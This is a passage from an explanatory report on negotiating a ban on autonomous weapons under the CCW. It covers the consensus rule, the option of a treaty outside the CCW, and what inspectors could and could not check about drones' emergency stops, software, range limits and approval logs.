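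The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can stop a proposal, according to AP. In 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations that most members wanted, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). By August 2026, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). That is just over half, which would be enough if the CCW decided by simple majority.

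The consensus rule has some merit. An agreement that Russia and the United States accept would cover many of the weapons most likely to matter. In 1995 the CCW's members also agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas many now think they need drones that can keep fighting when their signals are jammed.

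Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The mine treaty led its members to destroy tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Five members that border Russia have left since 2025 because they feared an invasion. Members of a binding ban on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure to leave when they felt most threatened.

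### What could inspectors check?

The CCW has no inspectors. The December draft encourages governments to exchange their methods of legal review voluntarily, while allowing for military and commercial secrets. Türkiye also stated for the record that the September report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

Suppose a government invited inspectors to check that its drones have an emergency stop. An officer sends the stop order, and a drone turns away from its target. The inspectors would know only that this drone obeyed that day. They could check whether the rest of the fleet carried the same software by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a program, without reading the program itself. But they would have to take fingerprints from many drones, and the government could load different software after they left.

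The demonstration also wouldn't show inspectors whether the order would get through jamming, or whether an operator watching twelve screens would notice the mistake in time to send it. Inspectors could test both in an exercise with a jammer and false targets. Few governments would let foreigners watch, because the results would show an enemy how to defeat the weapon.

Physical limits are easier to verify than software. A drone whose battery lasts 40 minutes at 30 metres per second can't fly more than 72 kilometres, whatever its program allows. Finding no radio receiver in the wreckage proves that nobody could have called the drone back by radio, but finding one doesn't prove that somebody could have, since it may have been jammed or switched off. A UN report didn't end the dispute over whether the Kargu-2 drone in Libya had chosen its own targets.

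To check compliance with a chain-of-command clause, investigators could ask who authorised an attack, when, and under which orders. If a log shows that one officer approved 40 attacks in 80 seconds, or one every two seconds, the officer can hardly have assessed them separately. More time between approvals wouldn't prove that the officer used it to think, or that the information on the screen was correct. A log could also name an officer for every attack even if a coordinating machine had in practice chosen all the targets and the officer had accepted its list.

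The accused state normally holds these records. In the Vincennes case, the US Navy's investigators could use the ship's tapes, but Iran's could not. A treaty would therefore depend heavily on each state investigating itself. The December draft requires effective internal procedures for these investigations, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the findings or keep the data an investigation would need.

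A defence ministry has the most access before it pays for a weapon. In its notice for a March 2026 briefing, listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) calls procurement a "consequential phase" for putting such requirements into practice. A ministry can write into the contract a maximum time for a stop order to reach the weapon under jamming, and refuse delivery if the weapon exceeds it.
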